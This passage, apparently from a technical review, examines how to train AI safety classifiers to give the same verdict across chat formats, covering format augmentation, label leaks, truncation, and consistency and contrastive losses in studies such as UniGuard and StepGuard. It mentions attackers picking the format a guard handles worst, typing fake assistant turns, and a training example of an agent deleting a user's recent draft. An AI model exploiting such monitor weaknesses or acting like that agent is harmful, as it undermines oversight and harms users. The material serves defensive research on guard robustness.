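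Role names and delimiters can also vary independently. In the listed examples, "Human" always comes with "AI" and a colon, and XML tags always contain "user" and "assistant". A program that combines four pairs of names, four kinds of delimiter and three kinds of spacing can produce 48 formats, with no name tied to one kind of delimiter. Nobody has shown that this works better than a list of fixed templates, but it takes only a few more lines of code.

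A program can change delimiters without rewording the exchange. As in a paired test, a program should write the formats wherever it can, because a language model may change the meaning. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn multiple-choice questions into other kinds of question. Two more models checked each rewrite and another settled disagreements, but human annotators still found that about one rewrite in twelve did not preserve the intended answer.

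### How often to use each format

A developer can give every format the same share $\pi_f$ of the training data, or match the shares to the traffic the classifier will receive.

Sampling formats in proportion to real traffic makes sense for a company that trains a classifier for its own product, but rare formats then contribute little to the average loss. Sampling all formats equally suits a classifier for public release, because its developer can't know where others will use it. Equal sampling is also safer when users can influence the format, for instance by pasting in a transcript, because an attacker will look for the format that the classifier handles worst, however rare it is.

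A compromise is to mix the two. Let $d_f$ be the share of format $f$ in the traffic, $|F|$ the number of formats and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_f = \lambda\,\frac{1}{|F|} + (1-\lambda)\,d_f$$

With five formats and $\lambda = 0.5$, a format with 2% of the traffic gets 11% of the training data, and one with 90% gets 55%.

"Equal shares" can mean two things when families have several variants. Suppose six families have ten variants each and the minimal family has one. If the program first picks a family and then a variant, the minimal format gets 14% of the draws. If it picks from all 61 variants at once, the minimal format gets 1.6%. Mistral describes a random choice but doesn't specify which method it used.

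### One draw or several copies

Drawing one format per item keeps the training set the same size. Including each item several times in different formats takes more computation, but it shows the classifier directly that the label stays the same when the format changes.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on rendering each example in several formats, although their formats differ by much more than delimiters. They trained GLM4-9B, a general language model, on exam questions in four forms: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. They then measured how often it solved a question in all four forms.

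| Training data | Size (multiple choice only = 1) | Solved in all four forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | – | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only, with repeats | 1.9 | 12.1% |
| 10% of questions in all four forms, chosen at random | 1.3 | 16.2% |
| 30% of questions in all four forms, chosen at random | 1.9 | 17.0% |
| 30% in all four forms, chosen for inconsistency | 1.9 | 17.8% |
| Every question in all four forms | 4.0 | 19.6% |

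More data in one form didn't help, but putting 10% of the questions in all four forms gave over half of the full gain. Choosing the questions on which the model was least consistent helped a little here, but on Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than choosing 30% at random.

The experiment supports training on several formats, and suggests that a developer who wants copies of items in different formats needn't make them for every item. It doesn't show that copies work better than showing each question once in a random format, because Liu and colleagues didn't test that condition. That comparison would matter for a recipe like Shieldstral's.

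Drawing one format per item is a reasonable default, especially if the program redraws the format each time training passes over the data. With three passes and seven equally likely families, an item appears in 2.6 different families on average, with no extra training compute. A developer who wants to add a consistency loss needs multiple copies of each item, because that loss compares the classifier's outputs for different renderings of the same item.

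If each exchange is copied into several formats, where the copies fall in the training order may matter. Models train on batches, which are small groups of items processed together. For image classification, *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) compared putting many altered copies of an image in the same batch with spreading them over neighbouring batches. With large numbers of copies, accuracy on new images kept improving when the copies shared a batch but began to fall when they were spread out. Whether this holds for conversations in different formats is an open question, but it is easy to test.

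### Formats to keep back for testing

To test whether the classifier can handle unseen formats, the developer must keep some formats out of training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) did this with prompt templates, training on 5 or 10 of them and testing on others. For delimiters, the developer should keep out a whole family. Of Shieldstral's families, Markdown would be a weak test because it only puts asterisks around a label and a colon, and XML would be a harder one.

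A developer who adjusts the recipe until it does well on the held-out family has in effect trained on that family. It therefore helps to hold out two families, one for adjusting the recipe and one for a single test at the end. Holding out each family in turn tests the recipe more fully but takes one training run per family.

Developers need to split the conversations, as well as the formats, into training and test sets. Liu and colleagues split their questions before rewriting them, so that no question could appear in both sets in different forms. If a developer renders the conversations first and splits them afterwards, the classifier may recognise a test conversation from training and give the right verdict in a format that it can't otherwise handle.

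Holding out a family of formats from training is awkward if the product uses that family. One solution is to train without it first, to measure how well the method works on formats the classifier has not seen, and then train again on every format for release. The test result then applies to the method rather than to the released classifier.

### When the format gives away the label

Merging datasets can turn the format into a clue to the label. Suppose source A has 1,000 conversations, all formatted with brackets, and 80% of them are unsafe. Source B also has 1,000, all in XML, and 20% of them are unsafe. A classifier that used only the format, labeling bracketed conversations unsafe and XML conversations safe, would be right on 1,600 of the 2,000, or 80%.

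The remedy is to assign the formats at random within each source, so that half of A and half of B end up in each format:

| | Brackets, unsafe | Brackets, safe | XML, unsafe | XML, safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original formats | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Random formats within each source | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The same rule is now right 50% of the time, no better than chance. These figures are averages, and a real draw would usually fall within about 2 points of 50%. To get exactly 50%, the program can divide the safe and the unsafe items of each source evenly between the formats. Writing every item in every format also works. *BanglaShield* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, with each Bangla prompt in native script, in Roman letters and in a mixture of languages. The share of unsafe prompts differs considerably between its sources, but the written form does not predict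 the label because every prompt appears in all three forms.

Augmentation can also introduce a new leak. Suppose a developer has 1,000 safe conversations and 200 unsafe ones, all with plain labels, and balances the classes by writing each unsafe conversation in five formats, plain labels and four new ones. Each class now has 1,000 examples, but everything in the four new formats is unsafe. A rule that passes plain labels and blocks the rest would be 90% accurate on this data. Shieldstral's developers also duplicated items to balance their classes, but their program draws formats for both safe and unsafe pairs, which avoids this problem.

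Random delimiters can't remove a link between the label and the type of content. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for a guard model from the software company ServiceNow. About 29% of the conversations are unsafe, compared with 51% of the standalone prompts. A classifier that learned these base rates would need less evidence to block a standalone prompt. Evidence that gave a score of 0.40 in a conversation would give 0.63 in a prompt. Format could then affect the score if an operator's log looks so unlike a conversation that the classifier treats it as a standalone prompt. The developer would have to balance the labels within each type of content, or decide that the difference reflects real traffic and leave it in.

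Sources also differ in topic, length and style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so recognising any of these eleven was enough to know the label. Fomin put every text into the same chat template and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. One classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the shared template hadn't hidden where the texts came from.

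The classifiers for detecting attacks scored almost perfectly on new items from the datasets used in training. Their AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) was 8 to 16.5 points lower on datasets absent from training. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including balancing the classes, and none closed the gap. Deleting 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC either, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Randomising the delimiters during format augmentation removes one clue to a prompt's source, but the classifier still needs to be tested on an entirely new dataset.

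Shieldstral also defends against such clues by pairing the same harmful text with different questions in its training data. A violent message, for example, gets "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about fraud. A rule based only on the document, including its format, gets one of the two answers wrong. The defence is partial because a safe text gets "no" for every question.

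Counting the safe and unsafe items in each format is enough to reveal the simplest leaks. Metadata also needs checking, since a JSON record could have a field such as "attack_type" that is filled in only for unsafe items. Pham and colleagues instruct the language model that writes their training cases to avoid label leakage in the input fields.

### Delimiters inside the content

A message can contain the same string that a format uses to mark the message's end. *LatentMD* (2026) describes this problem with the row of backticks that marks a code block in Markdown, which can enclose a whole response, enclose code within it, or appear as plain text in an explanation of Markdown. If the training program uses XML tags, a message from a user who asks what `</user>` means will seem to end mid-sentence. Such items have more role markers than messages, and parsing them does not recover the original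 messages.

Quotation marks and backslashes inside a JSON string must be escaped. A standard JSON library does this automatically, but simply pasting text between quotation marks does not. *QuoteBench* (2026) measured the resulting damage on models' answers to 56 command-line tasks. All 56 of GPT-5.5's answers worked, and they still worked after being encoded and decoded with a JSON library. When a program pasted them into a JSON field without escaping, only 19 still worked. Ordinary chat has fewer quotation marks and backslashes than shell commands, so the damage would be smaller there, but conversations about code would have the same problem.

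Dropping the items that fail can bring back the label leak. Attackers sometimes type a fake assistant turn into their message. If the program removes such messages only from the formats they break, or moves them to other formats, the share of unsafe items no longer matches across formats. Removing them from all formats avoids the leak but leaves the classifier with no training examples of fake turns. It seems better to keep these messages with their correct labels and treat the text as the deployed system does, escaping it in the formats where that system escapes it and leaving it unescaped in the others.

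### Formats that hide where the response starts

Shieldstral's minimal format has no labels. A reader can guess where the answer begins in the rice exchange, but the text "Tell me how to pick a lock. First insert a tension wrench." could be either a request followed by an answer or two sentences from a user who has had no reply. Whether the assistant gave harmful advice depends on which reading is correct.

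Lone prompts make this worse because they enter Shieldstral's training data as raw text, so they look just like minimal exchanges. The two can be distinguished only by whether the query is about a prompt or a response.

This error shows up as identical documents with the same query and opposite labels. If both readings are equally common, training can at best push the score towards 0.5, where small disturbances flip the verdict. A parsing check can't help, since a program can't recover the two parts from this format either. One option is to use the minimal format only with questions about the whole exchange, such as whether any of it is unsafe.

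### Labels that no longer fit

A label often applies to only one message. In AprielGuard's scheme, the safety label describes the last message in the conversation, whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the assistant refuses, so the label is "safe". If a faulty program drops the refusal, the conversation ends with the user's question, which is then wrongly labeled "safe".

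Renaming the speakers can have a similar effect when the instructions refer to them by name, as Llama Guard 4's do. A developer who changes "Agent" to "Bot" in the conversation should consider changing the instructions too. When Kasundra and colleagues translated their test conversations into eight languages, they avoided this kind of mismatch by leaving "User:" and "Assistant:" in English.

Two checks catch most of these cases. The program can record which message the label describes and confirm that the message is in the same position after rendering. It can also search for queries that mention a role not named in the document. If a language model did the rewriting, a person should also read a sample, because these checks can't detect changes in meaning.

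### Truncation

Some formats use more tokens than others. Suppose a classifier accepts at most 512 tokens and an exchange contains 500. Plain labels might add 6 tokens, and the exchange would still fit. JSON might add 30, and the last 18 tokens would be cut off. The end of the text is usually the end of the response, which is often the part the classifier has to judge. The difference grows with each message, so an extra 10 tokens per message adds up to 400 over 40 messages.

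Signs of truncation are missing closing tags, inputs of exactly the maximum length, and a higher share of cut-off items in the wordier formats. If truncation removes the harmful passage, the classifier learns to call harmless text unsafe, mostly in JSON. To prevent this, the program should shorten the conversation before rendering it, so that even the longest format fits and every format contains the same text. It should remove whole messages from the beginning, provided that the label doesn't depend on them.

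Another option is to split a long text into chunks. To test Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads only 512 tokens, Kasundra and colleagues split long inputs into overlapping chunks and used the highest score. But each extra chunk adds a chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless texts with ten chunks. A wordier format produces more chunks, so it has a higher false-positive rate even if the classifier is equally accurate on chunks from every format. A chunk from the middle of a message also has no marker showing who is speaking.

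Larger input windows make truncation rarer. Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that range, although the model can accept 256,000. Mistral also warns that very long documents can make the model's verdicts less reliable, so its verdict on a long agent log may be less reliable even when the whole log fits.

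## Training for the same verdict across renderings

Format augmentation gives every rendering of a conversation the same label, but the training loss is still computed separately for each rendering. Suppose a classifier gives an unsafe conversation a score of 0.9 with plain role labels and 0.6 in JSON, where 1 means certainly unsafe. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for the plain role labels and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the JSON, an average of 0.31. If both renderings scored 0.735, the average would also be 0.31, so a classifier that depends on the format can have the same loss as one that doesn't.

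The loss reaches zero only when both scores are 1, so a classifier that fit its training data perfectly would also be consistent on it. Few classifiers fit borderline conversations that well, and those are the conversations where a gap of 0.3 between the scores is most likely to change the verdict.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

A consistency loss is an extra term that grows with the difference between a classifier's outputs for two renderings of one item. A simple version is the squared difference between the scores $s_a$ and $s_b$. For an unsafe item, the total loss is then

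$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln s_a - \ln s_b\big) + \lambda\,(s_a - s_b)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The scores 0.9 and 0.6 add a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 (times $\lambda$), while two scores of 0.735 add nothing. Hejabi and colleagues apply the same principle to prompt templates.

Agreement alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that scores every input 0.5 has a consistency loss of zero. The consistency term can also pull a good score down. With $\lambda = 1$, it pushes the 0.9 score down slightly harder than the label loss pushes it up. A developer can prevent this by using a smaller $\lambda$, or by holding the better score fixed so that only the worse one moves.

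Pinneri and Louizos (2025) show in *Guarding the Meaning* that the choice of target score matters greatly when training a classifier to score renderings alike. They trained six guard models, without safety labels, to give paraphrases of a chat model's response the same score. The loss was the average distance between each paraphrase's score and a shared target. When the target was the mean score, fewer verdicts flipped, but the scores drifted towards "safe". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% of its former value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

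A more cautious target worked better. It was the 25th percentile of the safety scores when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and the 75th percentile when a few looked much less safe, so it stayed close to the majority. Accuracy rose by 2.8% for the larger models and 2.4% for the smaller ones, and flips still fell substantially. In format augmentation, labels keep the scores from drifting, so the choice of target should matter less.

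Paraphrasing can also change the meaning of a text, a problem that changing only the delimiters avoids. For example, Pinneri and Louizos treat "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, but the two arguably differ in meaning. A loss that pulls their scores together may train the guard to ignore a distinction it should make.

### UniGuard's training data

UniGuard, by Pham and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to train a guard model to give the same verdict across kinds of input. They started from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and took 1,000 safety cases from four public datasets. The prompts and responses came directly from those datasets, and a language model with its refusals removed wrote the rest.

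| View | Examples | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User prompts | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant responses | 496 | 130 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 275 |
| Agent traces | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Multi-agent traces | 1,994 | 1,042 |

These views differ greatly in content as well as in delimiters. The language model must write a "new safety case" each time and may not copy the source. In one published example, the source is a harmless answer about giving a good presentation at work. In the agent trace made from it, a user asks for help deleting old presentation files, and the agent deletes all of them, including a recent draft. In the conversation, the assistant advises a founder to hide evidence of bias from investors.

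Both views are unsafe, although the source is safe. The views of a "case" therefore share a theme but may differ in events and even in label. UniGuard's results are evidence about training on varied kinds of material, but only indirect evidence about training on varied delimiters.

### The contrastive loss

UniGuard's main added loss acts on the model's internal representation of each input, not on its verdict. The network condenses an input into a list of 256 numbers, its embedding, scaled to length 1. The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and lower when they don't. A contrastive loss makes this product high for inputs that belong together and low for the others:

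$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the other views in the batch with the same case and the same label as view $i$. $A(i)$ contains those plus the views to push away, and $I$ contains every view that has at least one partner. The temperature $\tau$ is set to 0.07, which amplifies small differences in similarity.

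Each training batch has 16 groups of two views, so a view typically has one partner and 30 others to distinguish it from. If all 31 are equally similar to the view, its loss is ln 31, or 3.4. If its similarity is 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 to each of the others, the loss falls to 0.35.

The contrastive loss had the intended effect on cases held out from training. Pham and colleagues found that a view's nearest neighbour among views of other kinds came from the same case 39.5% of the time with the loss, compared with 27.1% without it and 2.7% in the original Qwen3Guard.

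But the formula never compares verdicts, so similar embeddings can still get different scores. It also pushes apart two safe views from different cases, even though a safety classifier doesn't need to tell them apart.

### The calibration loss

UniGuard's other added loss concerns confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its own verdict. A classifier is well calibrated if verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The tester sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

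$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

If 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70 are right, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, or 10 points. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. For example, a classifier that always answers "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero on a test set that is half unsafe.

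UniGuard uses agreement between views as a guide to how confident it should be. Let $c_i$ be the confidence on view $i$, and $r_i$ the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on the other views with the same case and label. The loss for that view is

$$w_i\,\max\big(0,\;|c_i - r_i| - 0.05\big)^2$$

A gap within the 0.05 margin adds no penalty. The weight $w_i$ is 0.2 when the confidence is too high and 0.1 when it is too low, because a confident mistake is more harmful than an unnecessary referral to a human reviewer.

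For the two unsafe views scored 0.9 and 0.6 earlier, the 0.9 is too confident by 0.25 beyond the margin and adds 0.0125 to the loss. The 0.6 is too cautious by the same amount and adds 0.00625. In effect, this is another consistency loss that pulls the high score down twice as hard as it pulls the low score up.

When the model's verdict on a view is wrong, the formula can reward more confidence in that verdict. Suppose the model calls an unsafe view safe with a confidence of 0.6, but gives the partner view a 0.95 probability of being unsafe. The formula then favors raising the 0.6. The classification loss pushes the other way about 40 times as hard, so this flaw probably does little harm.

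### Results on new kinds of input

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose kinds of input Qwen3Guard was not built for:

- ATBench has 1,000 long records of agents using tools, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, generated with a language model and checked by hand.
- PolicyGuardBench, from Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, pairs the steps of a web agent with a rule, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step.
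- DynaBench, from *DynaGuard* (2025), has 543 handcrafted test dialogues, each with its own policy.

The table shows F1 for the original model, for UniGuard and for versions trained with only some of its losses. The last two columns give averages over the three benchmarks.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Average ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen3Guard 0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
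| Classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| All three (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

UniGuard scored 45.1 points higher than Qwen3Guard. Ordinary classification training on the new data accounted for 32.1 of those points (71%), and the two added losses together accounted for the other 13.0.

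The contrastive loss raises the average by 13.5 points when the calibration loss is absent and by 20.5 points, from 48.2 to 68.7, when it is present. The first figure is the better estimate of what the contrastive loss contributes to plain classification training, because the calibration loss lowers the average by 7.5 points without the contrastive loss and by only 0.5 with it. Most of the 7.5-point drop comes from PolicyGuardBench. Pham and colleagues don't explain the drop, and without repeated training runs it could partly be chance.

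Adding the calibration loss to the other two losses improves calibration, lowering the average ECE from 30.0 to 7.9 points. This matters to an operator who lets the classifier decide confident cases and sends the rest to a person. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that let the model decide at least 80% of cases in their development data. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard then decided 73% to 78% of cases. Without the calibration loss, the model decided only 34% to 42%, so reviewers would have received far more cases than planned.

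A plain consistency loss, which moves each view's prediction towards the average prediction for its case and label, did almost as well as the contrastive loss. Its average F1 was 68.4. A triplet loss, which pulls each view closer to a partner than to one view from another case, reached 69.1. Differences this small between single training runs don't show which loss is best. A developer who wants the same verdict across renderings can reasonably start with the consistency loss, which is much simpler and acts directly on the verdicts.

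The new training only slightly reduced Qwen3Guard's performance on standard tests. Across eight tests of prompts and responses, F1 fell by 0.35 points on average and by 1.0 point at most.

### How much of the gain is more flagging

The gains on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are less impressive than they look, because Qwen3Guard classified almost every record in them as safe. ATBench has 497 unsafe records and 503 safe ones, so a classifier that flagged every record would have 100% recall, 49.7% precision and an F1 of 66.4, which is the same F1 as UniGuard's.

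An F1 of 66.4 on this benchmark is compatible with any accuracy from 50% to 75%, so UniGuard may not be flagging everything. Pham and colleagues report neither its accuracy nor its recall on the benchmark. F1 can be misleading here, as Li and colleagues found when Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 61.9 on ATBench but got only 45.3% of the verdicts right, worse than random guessing.

In PolicyGuardBench, 42.4% of the pairs break the rule, according to Wen and colleagues. Flagging every pair would give an F1 of about 59.5, compared with UniGuard's 64.8. So on these two benchmarks, a model that always answered "unsafe" would show nearly all of the improvement over Qwen3Guard. UniGuard's confidence is somewhat informative, because its F1 on ATBench rises to 75.0 on the cases it is confident enough to decide. Accuracy, or F1 alongside the false-positive rate, would show how well it has learned to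 tell safe from unsafe.

### Removing one view at a time

Pham and colleagues also trained UniGuard without each kind of view in turn:

| View removed | Share of examples | Change in average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User prompts | 12% | −0.2 |
| Assistant responses | 6% | −0.2 |
| Conversations | 12% | −0.2 |
| Agent traces | 47% | −3.2 |
| Multi-agent traces | 24% | −2.0 |

Only the two kinds of agent trace matter much, and they are also the most numerous and the most similar to ATBench. Removing either kind does not cause a large loss, perhaps because the other can replace it. Removing both at once would be more informative, but that test is missing.

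There is also no single-view control, a model trained on the same number of examples in only one view. The 32.1 points from classification training therefore have at least two possible explanations. Training on several views may have taught the model to disregard the format of its input. Or the model may only have needed examples of agents behaving badly, in which case 8,482 agent traces in a single format might have worked as well. If so, the case for mixing views would be much weaker.

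Comparing versions that differ only in the loss avoids part of this problem. The versions with and without the contrastive loss learned from the same data, so extra examples can't explain the 13.5-point difference. That difference is the study's best evidence that tying views together helps, subject to the doubts about F1.

ATBench is also less new to UniGuard than the term "unseen" suggests. Its layout differs from those in the training data, which imitate the agent frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, but 71% of the training examples are records of agents calling tools. The content overlaps too, because Pham and colleagues generated their agent traces from a list of 14 failure modes that matches, item by item, the one Li and colleagues use to sort unsafe behaviour. ATBench therefore tests UniGuard on a new layout of a familiar kind of input, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge by calling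 the benchmark "schema-unseen".

The policies in the other two benchmarks are new to UniGuard, whose training data contained none. Relevant training data helped more here than a larger model. Adding examples based on PolicyGuardBench's training set raised UniGuard's F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, while an 8-billion-parameter version reached only 65.8. PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained specifically for the task, scores 87.6.

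### StepGuard's contrastive data

StepGuard, the small agent guard whose performance held steady when actions changed from JSON to shell commands, also has "contrastive" training. The term refers to its data, and the training uses no contrastive loss. Zheng and colleagues generated matched runs in which the agent reaches a risky step and then takes the unsafe action, refuses, or notices the danger and finds a safe way to continue. The history up to that step is the same in all three, so the guard can't infer the label from it.

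StepGuard's data keeps the setting and changes the action, which changes the label. Format augmentation does the reverse, changing the form and keeping the label. A classifier that ignores its input can satisfy a consistency loss, but it can't separate StepGuard's matched actions.

The training has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, which left a guard that blocked too much. It classified 91.1% of unsafe items correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second is reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples. The guard generates eight answers to each item, and an answer earns half a point for the right verdict and another half if it also names the right source of risk. Training then favours the answers that scored higher than the others for the same item.

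Training gives slightly more weight to whichever class has more errors. If accuracy on safe items lags 10 points behind the target balance, updates on safe items count for about 1.2 times as much. The gap in accuracy between the two classes was 8.0 points with these weights, compared with 13.0 for the same reinforcement learning without them.

This method could explain why StepGuard's verdicts depend more on what an action does than on its surroundings. If so, StepGuard might also classify a harmless booking as harmless when it is written as a shell command. But Zheng and colleagues don't describe varying how actions are written in the training data, so nothing in the method directly trains the guard to treat JSON and shell versions as equivalent. Tool names also still affect StepGuard's verdicts somewhat. In a review of its errors, 134 of 307 false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive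 tools. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that their five specialised guards are too few to identify which property made StepGuard stable.

Format augmentation is easy to combine with matched actions. A program could write each safe action and its unsafe counterpart in both JSON and shell form, giving four examples with the same history. A consistency loss would train the guard to score both versions of an action alike, while the labels would train it to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. To test whether varying the format improves on StepGuard's method, researchers could train one guard on all four versions and another on the same number of examples drawn only from the JSON pairs.

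## Whether training on many formats carries over to unseen ones

No list of training formats can cover everything that operators will send to a classifier, so training on many formats is most useful if it also helps with formats outside the list. To test this fairly, developers would train two models on the same conversations for the same number of steps. The first model's conversations would all be in one format, and the second's would be spread over several. The developers would compare the two models on families of formats that were absent from both training sets.

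Here is an invented result, in percentages of correct verdicts:

| Trained on | Formats from its own training | Unseen formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One format | 88 | 78 |
| Many formats | 87 | 85 |

The single-format model loses 10 points on unseen formats. The many-format model scores 7 points higher there, so variety closes 70% of the gap, at a cost of one point on familiar formats. With $s$ for the single-format model's scores and $m$ for the many-format model's, the share of the gap closed is

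$$G = \frac{m_{\text{unseen}} - s_{\text{unseen}}}{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{unseen}}}$$

This ratio means little without the raw scores. If the single-format model lost only 1 point and training on several formats recovered 0.7 points, $G$ would also be 70%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. $G$ can exceed 100% when training on several formats improves the model on the task overall.

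The measured benefit of training on many formats also depends on which single format is used for comparison. Suppose a model trained on one format scores 78 on unseen formats, and a model trained on many formats, including XML, scores 85. If a model trained on XML alone scores 84, then six of the seven points could come from including XML, and variety itself might add only one. Developers can check this by training a separate model on each format in the mixture and comparing the best of them with the model trained on the whole mixture.

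Mistral claims in *Shieldstral* that varied delimiters improve generalisation to real-world dialogue formats, but none of its ablations varied them. The ablations covered only the training data, model merging, and full fine-tuning versus LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A second Shieldstral trained with one family of delimiters would have provided the comparison needed to test the claim.

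Mistral tested whether Shieldstral's training carries over to unseen safety policies. It wrote a separate list of 52 harm categories for the test, named and grouped differently from the 73 in training, and Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. However, 10 of the 12 broad classes in the test have a counterpart in training, so most of the policies were new variants of familiar ones.

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on new kinds of input but did not compare it with a control trained on only one kind. The controlled experiments below come from other tasks, some more similar than others to using a safety classifier on text with a delimiter it was not trained on.

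### New wording in a familiar order

*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the one above, with models that label table columns. Each prompt contains some values from a column, such as London, Boston and Seattle, and a list of possible labels. The model has to pick the right label, here "Location". As in safety classification, the answer comes from a fixed set and shouldn't depend on how the prompt is written.

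One study trained some models on one template and others on three, then tested both groups on two new templates. The first new template was deliberately chatty ("It would be cool, I think") and the second was a plain paraphrase. The table gives the average F1 of three of Google's FLAN language models, each trained on 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the labelled columns in two datasets.

| Dataset | Trained on | Template used by both | Unseen, chatty | Unseen, plain |
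| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOTAB | One template | 66.6 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| SOTAB | Three templates | 69.6 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| VizNet | One template | 62.3 | 48.6 | 57.6 |
| VizNet | Three templates | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.4 |

On SOTAB, the models trained on one template scored 8.0 points lower with the chatty prompt than with the template they were trained on, while the models trained on three templates scored 1.5 points lower. $G$ is 119% because the models trained on three templates also did better on the shared template. In this case, the two drops describe robustness better than $G$ does.

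But the unseen templates are less new than they look. Every prompt has an instruction, the column's values and the list of labels, and the templates put these in different orders:

| Template | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Training template used by both groups | Instruction, labels, values |
| First extra training template | Values, instruction, labels |
| Second extra training template | Instruction, values, labels |
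| Unseen, chatty | Instruction, values, labels |
| Unseen, plain | Values, instruction, labels |

Both unseen templates put the values before the labels. The models trained on one template had never seen that arrangement, but the models trained on three had seen the exact order used in each test template. The improvement could therefore come from learning those orders, in which case the models only had to generalise to new wording. A model trained on just one of the extra templates might have done nearly as well.

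Meng and colleagues filled each of the three templates with a different sample of the column's values, favouring long entries in one, short entries in another and random entries in the third. A model trained on all three therefore saw more of each column than a model trained on one, whereas format augmentation for a safety classifier adds no new content.

Switching a classifier trained on "User:" and "Agent:" to new role labels, such as "Customer:" and "Helper:", would be a similar step, because the wording changes but the layout stays familiar. The experiment gives some reason to expect the classifier to handle that change. It is less relevant to a change from labelled lines to JSON.

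Meng and colleagues found a much larger effect when they fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, on SOTAB. After training on one template, the model's F1 averaged 58 points lower on the two unseen templates than on the training template. Training on three templates raised F1 on the plain prompt to about the level of the training template. It also raised F1 on the chatty prompt by 33 points, but this was still roughly 25 points below the one-template model's score on its training template.

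Full fine-tuning may have made Llama more dependent on its template, but the comparison can't establish this because the models trained with LoRA were from a different family. Developers of safety classifiers have reason to check whether the training method matters. Mistral chose LoRA for Shieldstral after finding that the two methods gave similar F1 scores (87.1% for LoRA and 87.8% for full fine-tuning on one benchmark), but such scores wouldn't show whether the two versions perform differently on new formats.

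### Variety or extra training

In the FLAN experiments above, the models trained on three templates also had three times as many training prompts. To separate the effect of template variety from that of prompt count, Meng and colleagues trained one set of models on all 130,471 SOTAB training columns in one template, and another on a third of the columns, each in three templates, so both sets had the same number of prompts.

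The models trained on one template did best on that template, but those trained on three varied less across the test prompts. For FLAN-UL2, the largest of the three models, the variation was nearly 4 points with one training template and 2.3 with three. This is good evidence that variety helps even without extra prompts, particularly since the models trained on three templates were trained on far fewer columns. It also suggests that the benefit may be modest for a model with plenty of data. Shieldstral is such a model, with 54 million samples, although many of them reuse the same content.

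Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran a harder test in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks and their own templates. The baseline used one template per dataset, while the other models saw every example in all of its dataset's templates, about six on average. A control trained the two smallest models on single templates for five passes, to roughly match the number of training steps.

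The scores below are Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is the average over all test templates, and the second uses only the worst template for each dataset.

| Model | One template per dataset | One template, five passes | All templates, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 / 30.8 | 51.9 / 35.4 | 55.4 / 40.6 |
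| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.9 / 21.0 | 49.4 / 24.2 | 53.1 / 31.0 |
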